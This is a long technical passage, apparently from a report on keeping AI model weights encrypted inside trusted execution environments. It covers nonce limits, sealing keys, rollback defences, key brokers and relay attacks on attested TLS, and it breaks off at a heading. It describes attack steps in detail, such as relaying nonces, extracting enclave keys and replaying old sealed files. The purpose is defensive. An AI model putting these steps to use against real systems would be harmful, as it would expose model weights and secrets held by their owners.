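A single key could encrypt the whole model about 18,000 times before reaching the limit. During training, a company that saved a one-terabyte snapshot every hour for 90 days under one key would reach 12 percent of the limit. Training snapshots often include several extra numbers for each weight, and if these made each snapshot seven times larger, the share would rise to 84 percent. Using a new key for each snapshot would avoid approaching the limit.

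These probabilities assume a working generator. With the Zen 5 fault, if each 32-bit RDSEED read failed independently 10 percent of the time, a program that built each nonce from three reads would get an all-zero nonce about once in a thousand chunks. Around 238 chunks of the model would then share a nonce, which would expose weights directly, although the same fault would only weaken most keys.

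Counters avoid that risk. Shay Gueron, who has proposed a variant of AES-GCM with longer nonces, warns that tracking a counter is often burdensome or prone to error, which is why many systems choose random nonces. Weight files make this easier because every chunk already has a number. Chunk 0 can use nonce 0, chunk 1 can use nonce 1, and so on, with no other state to store.

The condition is that one file key must never encrypt two different versions of a file. Suppose the company encrypts version 7, finds a mistake in the weights, corrects it and encrypts the file again under the same key. Every altered chunk now reuses a nonce with different contents. A new random salt for each encryption prevents this, even if somebody forgets to change the version number. (Encrypting an unchanged chunk again under the same key and nonce reveals nothing new, because the output is identical.)

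NIST's limits may change, because NIST announced in 2024 that it would revise the current standard, SP 800-38D, which dates from 2007. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published in June, still contained no draft text. It confirmed that the revision will drop tags shorter than 96 bits, and it proposed a wider variant, wGCM, with 192-bit nonces and a possible limit of 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key. A model owner can use 128-bit tags and chunk numbers as nonces without waiting for the revision.

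#### Keeping the chunks in place

Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from rearranging what it stores. If the enclave used random nonces and saved each one next to its chunk, the host could swap chunks 17 and 18 together with their nonces and tags. Both chunks would decrypt without error, and the model would run with 8 MiB of its weights in the wrong places.

The enclave can prevent this by putting the model version, file name, chunk number and total number of chunks in the associated data. When it reads position 17, it checks the tag against the label "version 7, file 12, chunk 17 of 238,419". The swapped chunk carries a tag made for position 18, so the check fails. A chunk from version 6 fails for the same reason. Including the total also lets the enclave detect when the host has cut off the end of a file.

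Counter nonces and separate file keys already block most of these swaps, so the labels are partly redundant. They need no storage, because the enclave can reconstruct them, and they still help if a programmer mishandles the keys. If the host replaces all of version 7 with version 6, including the salt and wrapped key, the labels reveal the swap only if the enclave knows from a source outside the host's control that it should be loading version 7.

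### Weights that already exist in readable form

All this protects the weights only once the enclave encrypts them, and the company had a readable original before then. Pattern Labs and Anthropic combine destroying that original with tighter security on the machines that train the model and prepare it for release. The alternative to securing those machines this way is to train the model inside a TEE.

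Hardened training works with the equipment and tools that developers already have, but it leaves the weights exposed for a long time. They sit in readable form on machines that administrators and researchers use for the weeks or months it takes to train a large model. Deletion is also hard to prove because the company must account for every snapshot and backup, and it must still look for stray copies after deployment. Throughout, the company relies on people whom the enclave was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust.

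Training inside an enclave removes that exposure. At the start the weights are random numbers with no value to a thief, and every later snapshot leaves the enclave encrypted. But the protected boundary has to include all the accelerators and the connections between them, and researchers would lose direct access to the weights for debugging. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the design of confidential training out of their paper, and did not cover links between accelerators even for running a finished model.

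A claim that a model's weights have "never existed outside an enclave" needs strong evidence, and for most companies the realistic choice today is to train in a hardened environment and then destroy the plaintext weights. Before deleting anything, the company should confirm that the data key will survive a restart and have the enclave read the encrypted file back from disk, decrypt it and check that its hash matches the original's.

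### Sending a model to an enclave

The company still has to get its readable weights into the enclave across a network that the host controls. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, published a protocol that does this. The group, at the University of Cambridge, wanted auditors to test a model without seeing its weights, and the model's owner to submit it without seeing the test. Their PREPARE protocol takes a model into an enclave and rounds its weights to fewer bits, so that it fits in a smaller enclave for testing:

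1. The enclave starts and generates a key pair. Anyone may have the public key, while the private key stays in the enclave.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the public key and the enclave's measurement, and the enclave publishes it.
3. The owner checks the signature and compares the measurement with those of known, trusted programs.
4. From the public key, the owner generates a symmetric key, k, and an encrypted form of it, c, that only the private key can open. The owner encrypts the model with k and sends the result together with c.
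5. The enclave recovers k from c and decrypts the model.
6. It produces the smaller model and hashes both versions. A second attestation links the two hashes, so outsiders can verify that one model came from the other.
7. It encrypts the smaller model under k, returns it to the owner, publishes the second attestation and shuts down.

The second step prevents the host from replacing the enclave's public key with its own, receiving the model and decrypting it. To do this, the host would need a valid attestation that pairs its own key with a trusted program's measurement.

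#### Details an implementer has to settle

Schnabl and colleagues say they left out replay prevention and key rotation, both of which a real system needs. Their pseudocode also encrypts the smaller model with c, apparently by mistake, since the accompanying text correctly uses k. The value c has crossed the network, so a programmer who followed the listing would encrypt the model with something the host already had.

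The owner and the enclave both encrypt under k, so they must also avoid using the same nonces. If each numbered its chunks from zero, the first chunk of the full model and the first chunk of the smaller one would share a nonce, as would each later pair. Deriving two keys from k with HKDF, one for each direction, prevents the two sides from using the same nonce under the same key.

The host can also record the transfer and keep the recording. The prototype protected k with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Schnabl and colleagues mention post-quantum algorithms as an alternative. A company that expects its weights to stay valuable for many years should use those algorithms here, since the recording contains the whole model and would remain after the original was deleted.

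PREPARE doesn't by itself satisfy RAND's level 4 condition, because the owner generates k on its own machine. To adapt the protocol, the company would use k only to transfer the weights. Once they arrived, the enclave would generate its own data key and re-encrypt them as described above, and the company would destroy k and the unencrypted original. Someone who had recorded the transfer then couldn't decrypt it, as long as no copy of k or the enclave's private key survived.

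#### Setup and measured cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, with each weight rounded to 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered multiple-choice questions, summarising and toxic replies. They compared it with the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and with a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S graphics processor.

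| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores on the same size of server as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was only 10 percent slower than the same number of ordinary cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because a Nitro enclave needs a larger server, part of which stays with the host. The paper's summary puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure is for the four ordinary cores. At the measured prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a suitable graphics processor to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not test this.

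Those overheads are for running the model, and the paper gives no timing for PREPARE. The closest figure is up to two minutes for copying a model into the enclave. The model is about 4 GB at 4 bits per weight, so copying a terabyte at the same speed could take around eight hours. The company would spend that time once for each new version, plus the time to encrypt the weights again under the enclave's own key.

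## Keeping the key across restarts, updates and machines

Enclave memory loses its contents when the server loses power, so the company has to get its data key back into an enclave after every restart. If the company doesn't want to rely on an outside KMS to unwrap a stored copy, the enclave can seal the key to its own processor or copy it to other enclaves that are still running.

### How sealing works

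A processor that supports sealing contains a secret from manufacture. When an enclave asks for a sealing key, the hardware computes one from this secret and from facts about the enclave, such as its measurement. The hardware doesn't need to store the result, because the same enclave on the same chip gets the same key each time it asks. In the example, sealing would work like this:

1. The enclave generates the data key and encrypts the weights.
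2. It asks the hardware for a sealing key.
3. It encrypts the data key under the sealing key and erases the sealing key from memory.
4. The host stores the small sealed file next to the encrypted weights.
5. After a restart, the enclave asks again, gets the same sealing key and opens the file.

Here the sealing key serves as the wrapping key. The host can copy or delete the sealed file but can't open it, and an altered program gets a different sealing key. No usable copy of either key exists outside the enclave, so sealing fits the more workable reading of RAND's level 4 condition.

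Deciding what counts as the same enclave is the hard part. With a strict definition, the first bug fix locks the company out of its own model, but a loose one may let the host start some other program that gets the key.

### Exact program or same signer on Intel SGX

SGX isolates a single process, so a company might use it for a small program that only manages keys. Intel (2016) describes the starting secret as one of several unique keys that the factory puts in each processor's fuses, and states that Intel doesn't know this one, which customers have to take on trust.

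An SGX program requests its sealing key with an instruction named EGETKEY. The processor combines the fuse secret with the enclave's identity, the security version numbers of the program and the processor, some of the enclave's settings and a random value the program chose earlier. The programmer decides which of two identities to use:

- MRENCLAVE is the measurement of the exact program. Any change to the program produces a different key.
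- MRSIGNER identifies whoever signed the program. Every version the company signs for the same product can get the key.

MRSIGNER makes updates easy, but it gives the company's signing key much the same power as the right to edit a KMS policy. An attacker who steals the signing key can sign a program that opens the sealed file and prints the data key. The attack is harder than the AWS attack described earlier, because the attacker must also run the program on the one processor that can derive the sealing key. A dishonest host administrator can easily do so. Intel's simpler sealing function, sgx_seal_data, uses MRSIGNER by default, while sgx_seal_data_ex lets the programmer choose, so an evaluator should check which one the code calls.

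Security version numbers limit which old programs can read new data. A program can request keys only for its own version number or lower ones. Suppose the company fixes a serious bug and raises the number from 4 to 5. The fixed program can open files sealed at version 4 and reseal them at version 5, so that the buggy program can't open the resealed files. If the company forgets to raise the number, the host can restart the old program and exploit the bug to read the new data. The processor's own version number works similarly after a microcode update.

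To derive an old key again, the program needs the numbers it used at the time. In Fortanix's programming guide, the program stores them next to the sealed data, along with the random value and the enclave's settings. None of these is secret, but losing them could make the data unreadable.

SGX sealing keys are 128 bits long. A 256-bit data key sealed under one has at most 128 bits of protection, since an attacker can guess the sealing key instead. Nobody can search 2^128 keys today, but a company that relies on SGX sealing can't claim the 256-bit encryption that RAND asks for at level 2 and above.

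### Choosing the inputs on AMD SEV-SNP

On SEV-SNP, the virtual machine sends a request to AMD's security firmware over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can't read. The firmware returns a 256-bit key. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists what goes into it:

| Input | When the firmware includes it |
|---|---|
| A root key, which the program selects | Always |
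| Privilege level within the virtual machine | Always |
| Data that the host supplied at launch | Always |
| The author key, or the ID key if there is no author key | Always |
| A record of the optional fields selected | Always |
| Measurement | If the program selects it |
| Security version number of the program | If the program selects it |
| Firmware TCB version (its patch level) | If the program selects it |
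| Family ID, image ID and launch policy | If the program selects them |

The measurement is optional. If the program selects no optional fields and the company supplied no ID key, the host can start its own virtual machine on the same chip with the same launch data, make the same request, get the same key and open the company's sealed file. A reviewer of the Linux driver asked whether two guests could get the same key this way, and Brijesh Singh of AMD replied, "That could work."

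Selecting the measurement prevents this and has much the same effect as MRENCLAVE. The ID key offers something closer to MRSIGNER. The company uses it to sign a block of data containing the expected measurement, which the firmware checks at launch. The host therefore can't start an altered program under the company's ID key, but it can still start an old one that the company signed. To prevent an old program from getting the key, the company should also select the program's version number and raise it after each security fix.

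#### Changes of root key and firmware

The usual root key, the VCEK, comes from secrets unique to the chip. Cloud providers can also install a VLEK, which AMD derives from a seed allocated to the provider. By default, a key request uses the VLEK if the host has installed one and the VCEK otherwise. A program that uses the default could get a different sealing key after a reboot if the host installs a VLEK for one boot but not the other. Since version 1.54 of the specification, a program can specify which root key to use. The host can still disable the VCEK, but a program that specifies it then gets an error instead of the wrong key.

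A program that recorded the TCB version before a firmware update should be able to request its old key afterwards, because it can ask for a key tied to any TCB version up to the one the host has committed. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that committing a version stops the host from going back to earlier firmware.

For attestations, AMD derives the VCEK from a reported TCB version that the hypervisor sets. If sealing uses the VCEK in the same way, changing that setting would change the sealing key even if the program repeats its old request. A company should therefore test a real firmware update while a second enclave still holds the model-weight key.

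### Intel TDX, AWS Nitro and virtual TPMs

Intel (2025) specifies an optional sealing function for TDX. A program has to read a flag to find out whether the TDX software on its server offers the function. If it does, the program can call TDG.MR.KEY.GET to request a persistent key, choosing which measurements, settings and version numbers to include. Each key is tied to one platform. By default, a virtual machine that can migrate to other servers is not allowed to request one. If its configuration overrides this, the same request returns a different key after a move.

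*Loose SEAL*, a post on the Flashbots technical forum, calls sealed storage "conspicuously missing" from TDX and replaces it with an SGX enclave on the same machine. Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* describes a similar arrangement for TDX 1.5 and expects the native function in TDX 2.0. It works as follows:

1. The TDX machine generates a temporary key pair and gets a hardware report that contains a hash of the public key.
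2. The host passes the report and the public key to the SGX enclave.
3. The SGX enclave checks an authentication code in the report. Only the processor that made the report can verify this code, so a successful check proves that both enclaves are on the same processor.
4. The SGX enclave hashes its own MRENCLAVE sealing key together with the TDX machine's measurements, the TDX firmware version and a name for the key's purpose.
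5. It encrypts the resulting 32-byte key to the temporary public key and returns it with an attestation.
6. The TDX machine checks the attestation, including the SGX enclave's measurement, and decrypts the key.

Without the last check, the host could run a fake SGX enclave and supply a key it already knew. The TDX machine would then encrypt its disk with that key.

The resulting key is 32 bytes long, but its only secret input is a 16-byte SGX sealing key, so it has at most 128 bits of strength. The formula also includes the current firmware version, with no way to request an earlier one, so an update that changes the version changes the key. Cocoon warns that the key is lost forever if the processor fails. Its payment channels can fall back on a timeout, and it suggests that some machines use a key their owner knows. For model weights, a key known to the owner would violate RAND's condition.

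AWS Nitro enclaves have no disk of their own and no sealing key. After a restart, a Nitro enclave has to get its key from AWS KMS, another outside service or another enclave.

Some cloud machines offer a virtual trusted platform module (TPM) instead. A TPM is normally a chip that records measurements of the software a computer starts. It can seal data, which means encrypting it so that it can be decrypted only when the measurements match. A virtual TPM is a program that imitates this chip, and its protection depends on where it runs. If it runs in the host's software, a host administrator can read its keys or feed it false measurements.

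A virtual TPM can also run inside the enclave, at a more privileged level than the enclave's operating system. SEV-SNP has four privilege levels, and software can request sealing keys only for its own level or less privileged ones, so the operating system can't get the virtual TPM's key. The company still has to trust whoever wrote the virtual TPM, who may be the cloud provider, and check that the attestation covers the virtual TPM's code. The virtual TPM has to keep its own secrets across restarts, so it needs a sealing key or an outside KMS.

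### A reboot, two updates and a move

Suppose the company has sealed its data key in a file and the provider reboots the server for maintenance. The same program starts on the same chip, so it can open the file under any of these schemes. If the company later fixes a bug in the program, the program's measurement changes, and the new version cannot open a file sealed to the old measurement.

The company can plan for this by running both versions on the server at once. The old program checks the new one's attestation and gives it the data key, which the new program seals for itself. The old program needs a rule for recognising an acceptable successor. For instance, it could require approval signatures from two employees, which is stricter than the single signing key behind MRSIGNER. The company has to include the rule in the first version, because adding it later would change the measurement.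 Without the rule, the company has to keep running the old program to keep access to its model.

After a firmware update, an SGX program can request the old sealing key if it saved the version numbers, and then reseal the data key at the new version. But the host may have kept the old sealed file, which the old sealing key still opens. If a flaw in the old firmware let thieves extract sealing keys, resealing the same data key doesn't protect the weights from a thief who already has the old file and its sealing key. The company would have to encrypt the weights again with a new data key.

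Finally, the provider moves the company to another server, which can't decrypt a file sealed to the old chip. If the old server still works, its enclave can check the new enclave's attestation and send it the key. If the old processor has failed, the key is lost unless another copy exists.

In the table below, "lost" means that the new enclave can't open the sealed file, although a running enclave could still hand over the key.

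| Protection | Reboot | New program | Firmware update | New server | Who can open the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX with MRENCLAVE | Survives | Lost | Survives with saved version numbers | Lost | The same program on the same chip |
| SGX with MRSIGNER | Survives | Survives | Survives with saved version numbers | Lost | Any program the company signs for that product, at the same or a higher version, on the same chip |
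| SEV-SNP with measurement and VCEK | Survives | Lost | Should survive, but needs testing | Lost | The same program on the same chip |
| SEV-SNP with ID key and VCEK, no measurement | Survives | Survives | Should survive, but needs testing | Lost | Any program launched under that ID key on the same chip |
| TDX's own sealing, where available | Survives | Depends on the measurements chosen | Depends on the version numbers chosen | Lost | Any TDX machine on the same platform that matches the chosen values |
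| TDX with an SGX helper | Survives | Lost | Lost if the TDX version changes | Lost | The same program and firmware on the same chip |
| Outside KMS | Survives | Survives once the policy admits the program | Survives if the policy accepts the new version | Survives | Anyone the policy admits, and anyone who can edit it |

SEV-SNP can derive the same key on another server. A migration agent, a separate enclave that helps move virtual machines, can generate a root key called the VMRK and install it when the company's virtual machine launches. A sealing key derived from the VMRK does not depend on the chip. However, the agent has the root key, so the company must audit the agent's program as carefully as its own. A VLEK may also allow a move between one provider's servers, because AMD derives it for the provider and not for a single chip.

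### A key service spread over several enclaves

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an always-running enclave. If it holds the only copy of a key, that key could be lost when the enclave fails, so running several enclaves in different places would be safer. Each would run the same small key service and hold the same root key, which wraps the data keys of every model server. Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the open-source project dstack both include key services that run in enclaves.

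When the service first starts, one enclave has to generate the root key, but its empty memory doesn't show whether the service is new or the host has hidden the existing copies. An administrator therefore starts the service once in a setup mode. The enclave generates the root key and a key pair that identifies the service, and publishes the public key with an attestation. The company records that public key. If the host later sets up a rival service with its own root key, model servers can detect the wrong public key and refuse to use that service.

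To add a copy, the company starts the same program on another server. The new enclave sends its attestation to an existing one, which checks the hardware and the measurement. The new enclave must also check the existing one's attestation and recorded public key, or the host could plant a root key it already holds. The existing enclave then encrypts the root key so only the new enclave can decrypt it.

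Intel specifies a similar exchange for replacing a service TD, a helper machine that can manage another virtual machine's migration. The old and new helpers open a secure channel, exchange attestations and apply their own approval policies. They agree on a secret token, which the old helper uses to approve the replacement. The host makes the switch but can't appoint a new helper without the old one's approval. This exchange transfers control over a virtual machine, not a weight key, but a key service can use the same sequence to move to a new version of its program.

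If one copy fails, its replacement gets the root key from the others. If all of them fail together, a root key held only in memory is lost, along with every model that depends on it. If three copies were each down 1 percent of the time and their failures were independent, all three would be down together about one millionth of the time, or 32 seconds a year. Even a moment of shared downtime would destroy the key, and real failures are often related. A faulty update might crash all three copies, or the provider might suspend the company's account. The company should use more than one provider and update one copy at a time.

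Each copy can also seal the root key to its own chip, so the service survives a complete power cut. The company would then lose the key only if every chip failed or every sealed file disappeared. Alternatively, several employees could hold parts of a recovery key outside the enclaves. That would protect against losing all the hardware, but it would give people access to a usable key, which conflicts with RAND's level 4 condition and its level 5 ban on key retrieval.

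### Old files that still open

Sealing prevents the host from reading or changing a file, but it doesn't prevent the host from restoring an old copy. Suppose a key service seals its release policy along with its keys. On Monday, the policy accepts version 1.2 of the model server's program. On Wednesday, the company finds a serious bug in version 1.2 and removes that version from the policy. The host then restarts the key service with Monday's file. Because the file is genuine, it opens normally, and the service accepts version 1.2 again. The host can then exploit the bug to steal the data key.

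This attack is called a rollback. It can also reset the count of how many times a customer has loaded a model, or bring back a key that the company withdrew. The risk comes from data in the file that changes, so an old copy is no use to the attacker if the file contains only one model's data key and that key never changes.

Security version numbers don't prevent someone from restoring old files, because new programs can still read them. They only stop old programs from reading new files. AMD's commit command only stops the host from returning to old firmware. Cocoon says its protocol prevents replay attacks, but this refers to old requests for a key. Its keys stay the same after every reboot, so an old copy of an encrypted disk would still open. The company also can't delete an old sealing key, because the chip can always compute it again. With an outside KMS, the company can destroy an old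 wrapping key, which makes every file protected by it unreadable.

#### Counters and logs

A monotonic counter, which can go up but never down, lets an enclave detect an old file. For example, the enclave writes 58 in its new file and raises the counter to 58. If the host later supplies the file numbered 57, the enclave refuses it because the numbers don't match.

If the enclave raises the counter first and loses power before saving the file, the counter is at 58 but the latest file is 57, and the service locks itself out. If it saves the file first, it may restart with file 58 and the counter still at 57. It can then safely finish the update, as long as it never acts on a new state before raising the counter.

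The counter has to be somewhere the host can't reset it. The inputs to sealing on SEV-SNP and TDX don't include a counter of saved files, and the host can reset a counter in a virtual TPM that it runs. Physical counters in flash memory are slow and wear out with use, but this is less of a problem for weight keys than for most data. A policy that changed ten times a day would need only 3,650 updates a year, and a one-second delay for each would hardly matter.

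Several enclaves can keep the counter together, as in the research systems ROTE and Nimble. With five enclaves on separate servers, each update has to reach at least three. After a restart, the key service reads the latest value from at least three. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so at least one of the enclaves it reads from received the last update. An enclave that restarts with empty memory has to get the current value from the others before it counts towards the three. If most of the enclaves restart at once, someone has to set the counter again by hand, and that person could choose an old value.

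The company can also keep a log on a machine it controls. Whenever the key service saves a file, it sends the file's hash to the log. After a restart, it requests the latest hash from the log and includes a new random number. The log signs the hash and the number together, so the host can't replay an old response. Whoever runs the log can lie about the latest hash, but can't read any keys and would need the host's help to restore the matching old file. For a company with one key service and a few policy changes a week, this is probably the easiest defence to build, although the key service can't restart while the log is unreachable.

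## Releasing a key to an enclave that has proved what it runs

A company that keeps its wrapping key outside the model server has to send the data key to the server after every restart. The host carries the messages that deliver it and can read, delay, replay or replace any of them. The company therefore uses a key broker, a service that may be part of the KMS and that releases a key only after accepting the enclave's attestation.

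RFC 9334, the internet standard for remote attestation procedures (RATS), uses its own names for the participants. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina summarise them in *TLS and TEEs*: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. Here the enclave is the attester and the key broker is the relying party.

### The exchange, message by message

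Suppose the company's rented server has just restarted and its enclave needs the data key.

1. The enclave asks for the key, and the broker replies with a nonce, in this case a random number that it has never used before.
2. The enclave generates an ephemeral key pair, which it will use for this request and then erase. The private key stays in its memory.
3. The enclave hashes the public key together with the nonce and asks the hardware for an attestation that contains the hash. The hardware signs the hash along with the enclave's measurement.
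4. The enclave sends the attestation and the public key to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the attestation.
5. The broker compares the measurement and the state of the hardware with its release policy and decides whether this enclave may have this key.
6. The broker encrypts the data key to the public key, signs the result and sends it.
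7. The enclave checks the broker's signature, decrypts the data key and erases the private key. It can then decrypt the weights.

| Step | What the host sees | What the host could do without the step |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh nonce | The nonce | Replay an attestation from an earlier start |
| Key pair made in the enclave | The public key | Supply its own key pair and open the broker's reply |
| Hash of the public key in the attestation | The attestation, including the measurement | Send its own public key beside a genuine attestation |
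| Verification | The evidence on its way to the verifier | Write a false attestation with the right measurement |
| Policy decision | Whether the broker agreed | Run its own program in a genuine enclave and ask for the key |
| Encryption to the public key | An encrypted copy of the data key | Read the data key from the network |
| Decryption inside the enclave | Nothing new | Read the data key from whichever program outside decrypts it |

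A host gains little by replaying an old attestation, because the broker would encrypt the data key to a public key whose matching private key the enclave has already erased. But if one of those private keys leaked and there were no nonce, whoever held it could present the same old attestation at every later release and collect each new data key for as long as the policy accepted that program.

The enclave has to verify the broker's signature, a step that is easy to forget because the exchange appears to work without it. Anyone can encrypt to a public key, so without the signature the host could send the enclave a data key it chose itself, just as an attacker could leave a wrapped one on the disk. Only an enclave loading existing weights would detect this, because the tags on the encrypted chunks wouldn't verify. The measured program has to include the key that verifies the broker's signature,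 or the host could replace that key too.

A valid attestation also doesn't show how the enclave made its key pair. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that AMD's firmware signs the hash without interpreting it. An enclave with a faulty random number generator, such as the one on unpatched Zen 5 chips, could therefore get a valid attestation for a key pair that an attacker can guess.

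Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a system that releases a weight key on real hardware. The key decrypts a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model for one task. The adapter's owner and the client each connected to the enclave, sent a fresh challenge and checked the attestation. Only then did the owner send the decryption key and the client send its text. The checks rejected altered programs and altered boot settings before either party sent its secret. However, the cloud machine reported its security patches as out of date, so the researchers had to relax their strict policy to run the experiment.

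### How existing services release keys

The main cloud services follow this exchange with some changes. An AWS Nitro enclave includes its public key in an attestation, which it attaches to a request to AWS KMS. The KMS checks the attestation and encrypts its reply to that public key, so the host only relays encrypted data. AWS KMS is both verifier and broker. The wrapping key is normally generated in AWS's HSMs, though a customer can import one. A Nitro enclave can't have a graphics processor (GPU) attached, so the KMS has no GPU evidence to check.

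Azure Secure Key Release uses separate services to verify the enclave's evidence and release the key. The enclave sends its evidence to Microsoft's attestation service, which returns a signed token. The enclave then presents the token to Azure's key vault or managed HSM, where the customer has created or imported a key and attached a release policy. If the token satisfies the policy, the vault or HSM encrypts the key to a public key in the token and sends it to the enclave. A key marked for release can leave the HSM, unlike a wrapping key in AWS KMS. The token covers only the processor's enclave, so the program has to check any attached GPU separately.

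In Google's Confidential Space, the enclave exchanges a token from Google's attestation service for temporary credentials, then uses them to ask Google's Cloud KMS to unwrap the data key. The key typically originates in Cloud KMS, under the control of whoever owns the data. Cloud KMS replies over an ordinary encrypted connection and doesn't encrypt the reply under an attested public key, so someone who stole the credentials from the program could make the same request from elsewhere until the credentials expired. The token can also indicate whether an attached NVIDIA GPU is in its confidential mode, but this protects the weights only if the customer's policy requires that mode.

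Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift object in *Bellerophon* that Amazon and Microsoft each verify the enclave and manage its secrets, which restores much of the trust in the cloud provider that the enclave was meant to remove. The provider's verifier could approve an altered program, and the customer would have no independent check. The same objection applies to Google's default arrangement.

Trustee, the key broker of the open-source Confidential Containers project, lets the key's owner run both the broker and the verifier. Its exchange is close to the seven steps above, including the nonce and the encryption to an attested public key. The owner can create the key anywhere and load it into the broker, but has to run and secure the broker. Such services can be large; Jegan and colleagues put HashiCorp's Vault, a commercial secret manager, at more than 450,000 lines of code. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust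 Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* uses Confidential Containers with a key broker of this kind and "composite attestation", which combines evidence from more than one component.

| System | Where the key originates | Who verifies | CPU and GPU evidence together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | AWS KMS, unless the customer imports it | AWS KMS | No, since the enclave has no GPU |
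| Azure Secure Key Release | Azure's vault or HSM, unless the customer imports it | Microsoft's attestation service | No, the program checks the GPU separately |
| Google Confidential Space | Usually Google's Cloud KMS | Google's attestation service | The token can report the GPU's mode |
| Confidential Containers (Trustee) | Wherever the owner creates it | A service the owner can run | Yes, if the owner sets it up |
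| NVIDIA's 2026 flow | With the model's developer | An attestation verifier, with a separate key broker | Yes, under one nonce |

#### One decision for the processor and the GPU

A large model runs on GPUs, so a broker that checks only the processor may release the key to a sound enclave that then sends the weights to an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA avoids this by basing a single release decision on evidence from both the processor and the GPU. The verifier issues a nonce, and software in the enclave collects this evidence and its own measurements, all bound to that nonce. The verifier rejects the request if the GPU is in an unapproved state, even if every other check passes. The key broker then confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result before it releases the model key. The inference service accepts outside traffic only after it has loaded the model.

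The shared nonce shows that both chips answered the same recent challenge, but not that they are in the same server, because a host could forward the nonce to an approved GPU elsewhere and return its response. To rule this out, the measured program in the enclave has to collect the GPU's evidence over the same protected link that will later carry the weights.

### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

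The same forwarding trick works against some secure connections. Many systems send secrets over attested TLS, which adds an attestation to TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, instead of encrypting the data key to a public key as a separate step. In 2026, researchers described two attacks, diversion and relay, and showed that a client can accept a genuine attestation and still be connected to the wrong machine.

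In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the client's connection to a different enclave that runs the same program. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this attack in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Both designs send the attestation where TLS would normally send the server's certificate, so the client learns what program it has reached but loses the usual proof of whose server it is.

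*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if the other machine is somewhere an attacker can tamper with the hardware. An attacker who wants a weight key can easily meet that condition by buying a server with a genuine chip, then run the audited program on it and attack the chip in a laboratory. If the company's policy checks only the program and the patch level, that server qualifies for the key. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, so that the client can check who owns the server as well as what it runs.

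#### The relay attack

In a relay attack, the attestation comes from the right enclave but the connection ends at the attacker's machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of binding an attestation sent during the TLS handshake to the connection. They found a relay attack against all seven.

They measured how closely each binding tied the attestation to the connection's secrets. Level 1 ties it to the secret the two ends first agree on, level 2 to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and level 3 to the keys that encrypt the data sent afterwards, which would include a data key. Each binding's level comes from the first version of their draft, on the IETF website.

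| What the attestation contains | Where the researchers found it | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, in an earlier version | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | No product named | None |
| Server's public key | No product named | None |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's revised specification | None |
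| Early exporter, a value computed near the start of the handshake | No product named | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named | 1 |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | A version of the IETF draft | 1 |

The difficulty of the attack depends on the binding. If the attestation contains only a nonce, the attacker doesn't need to steal anything. Sardar (2026) shows that the attacker can forward the client's nonce to a genuine enclave and return the enclave's attestation as its own. The client accepts the attestation because nothing in it identifies the key at the other end of the connection.

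If the attestation also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. Miladinovic and colleagues, who develop the confidential-computing platform Cocos AI, describe the attack on their own product. Applied to the company's weight key, it would go as follows:

1. The company's broker connects to the enclave and sends a nonce, which the attacker intercepts and forwards.
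2. The enclave generates a key pair and returns an attestation that covers the public key and the nonce.
3. The attacker extracts the private key from the enclave and uses it to complete the TLS handshake with the broker.
4. The broker checks the signature, nonce, public key and measurement. All of them are correct, so it sends the data key, which the attacker reads.

The third step is demanding. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw in Cocos AI, lists physical access, transient execution attacks (which exploit instructions the processor runs speculatively) and side channels as ways to get the private key. Miladinovic and colleagues still accept the criticism, because their protocol's security depended entirely on that one key staying secret.

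Press coverage made the finding sound broader than it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of a report by The Register, described connections silently redirected to a compromised machine and named Contrast and Meta's system for WhatsApp, but didn't mention that an attacker may first need to steal a private key. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told The Register that confidential computing doesn't remove dependence on other services such as key management. That is a fair warning about key brokers, whether or not they use TLS.

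Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with lower scores for several hardware flaws, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading for products like Cocos AI, where the attacker may need a hardware flaw to get the private key. It is fairer for a nonce-only binding, which fails even if the hardware has no flaws. An ordinary review can also miss the problem, as when Trail of Bits audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack.

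#### Replies and repairs

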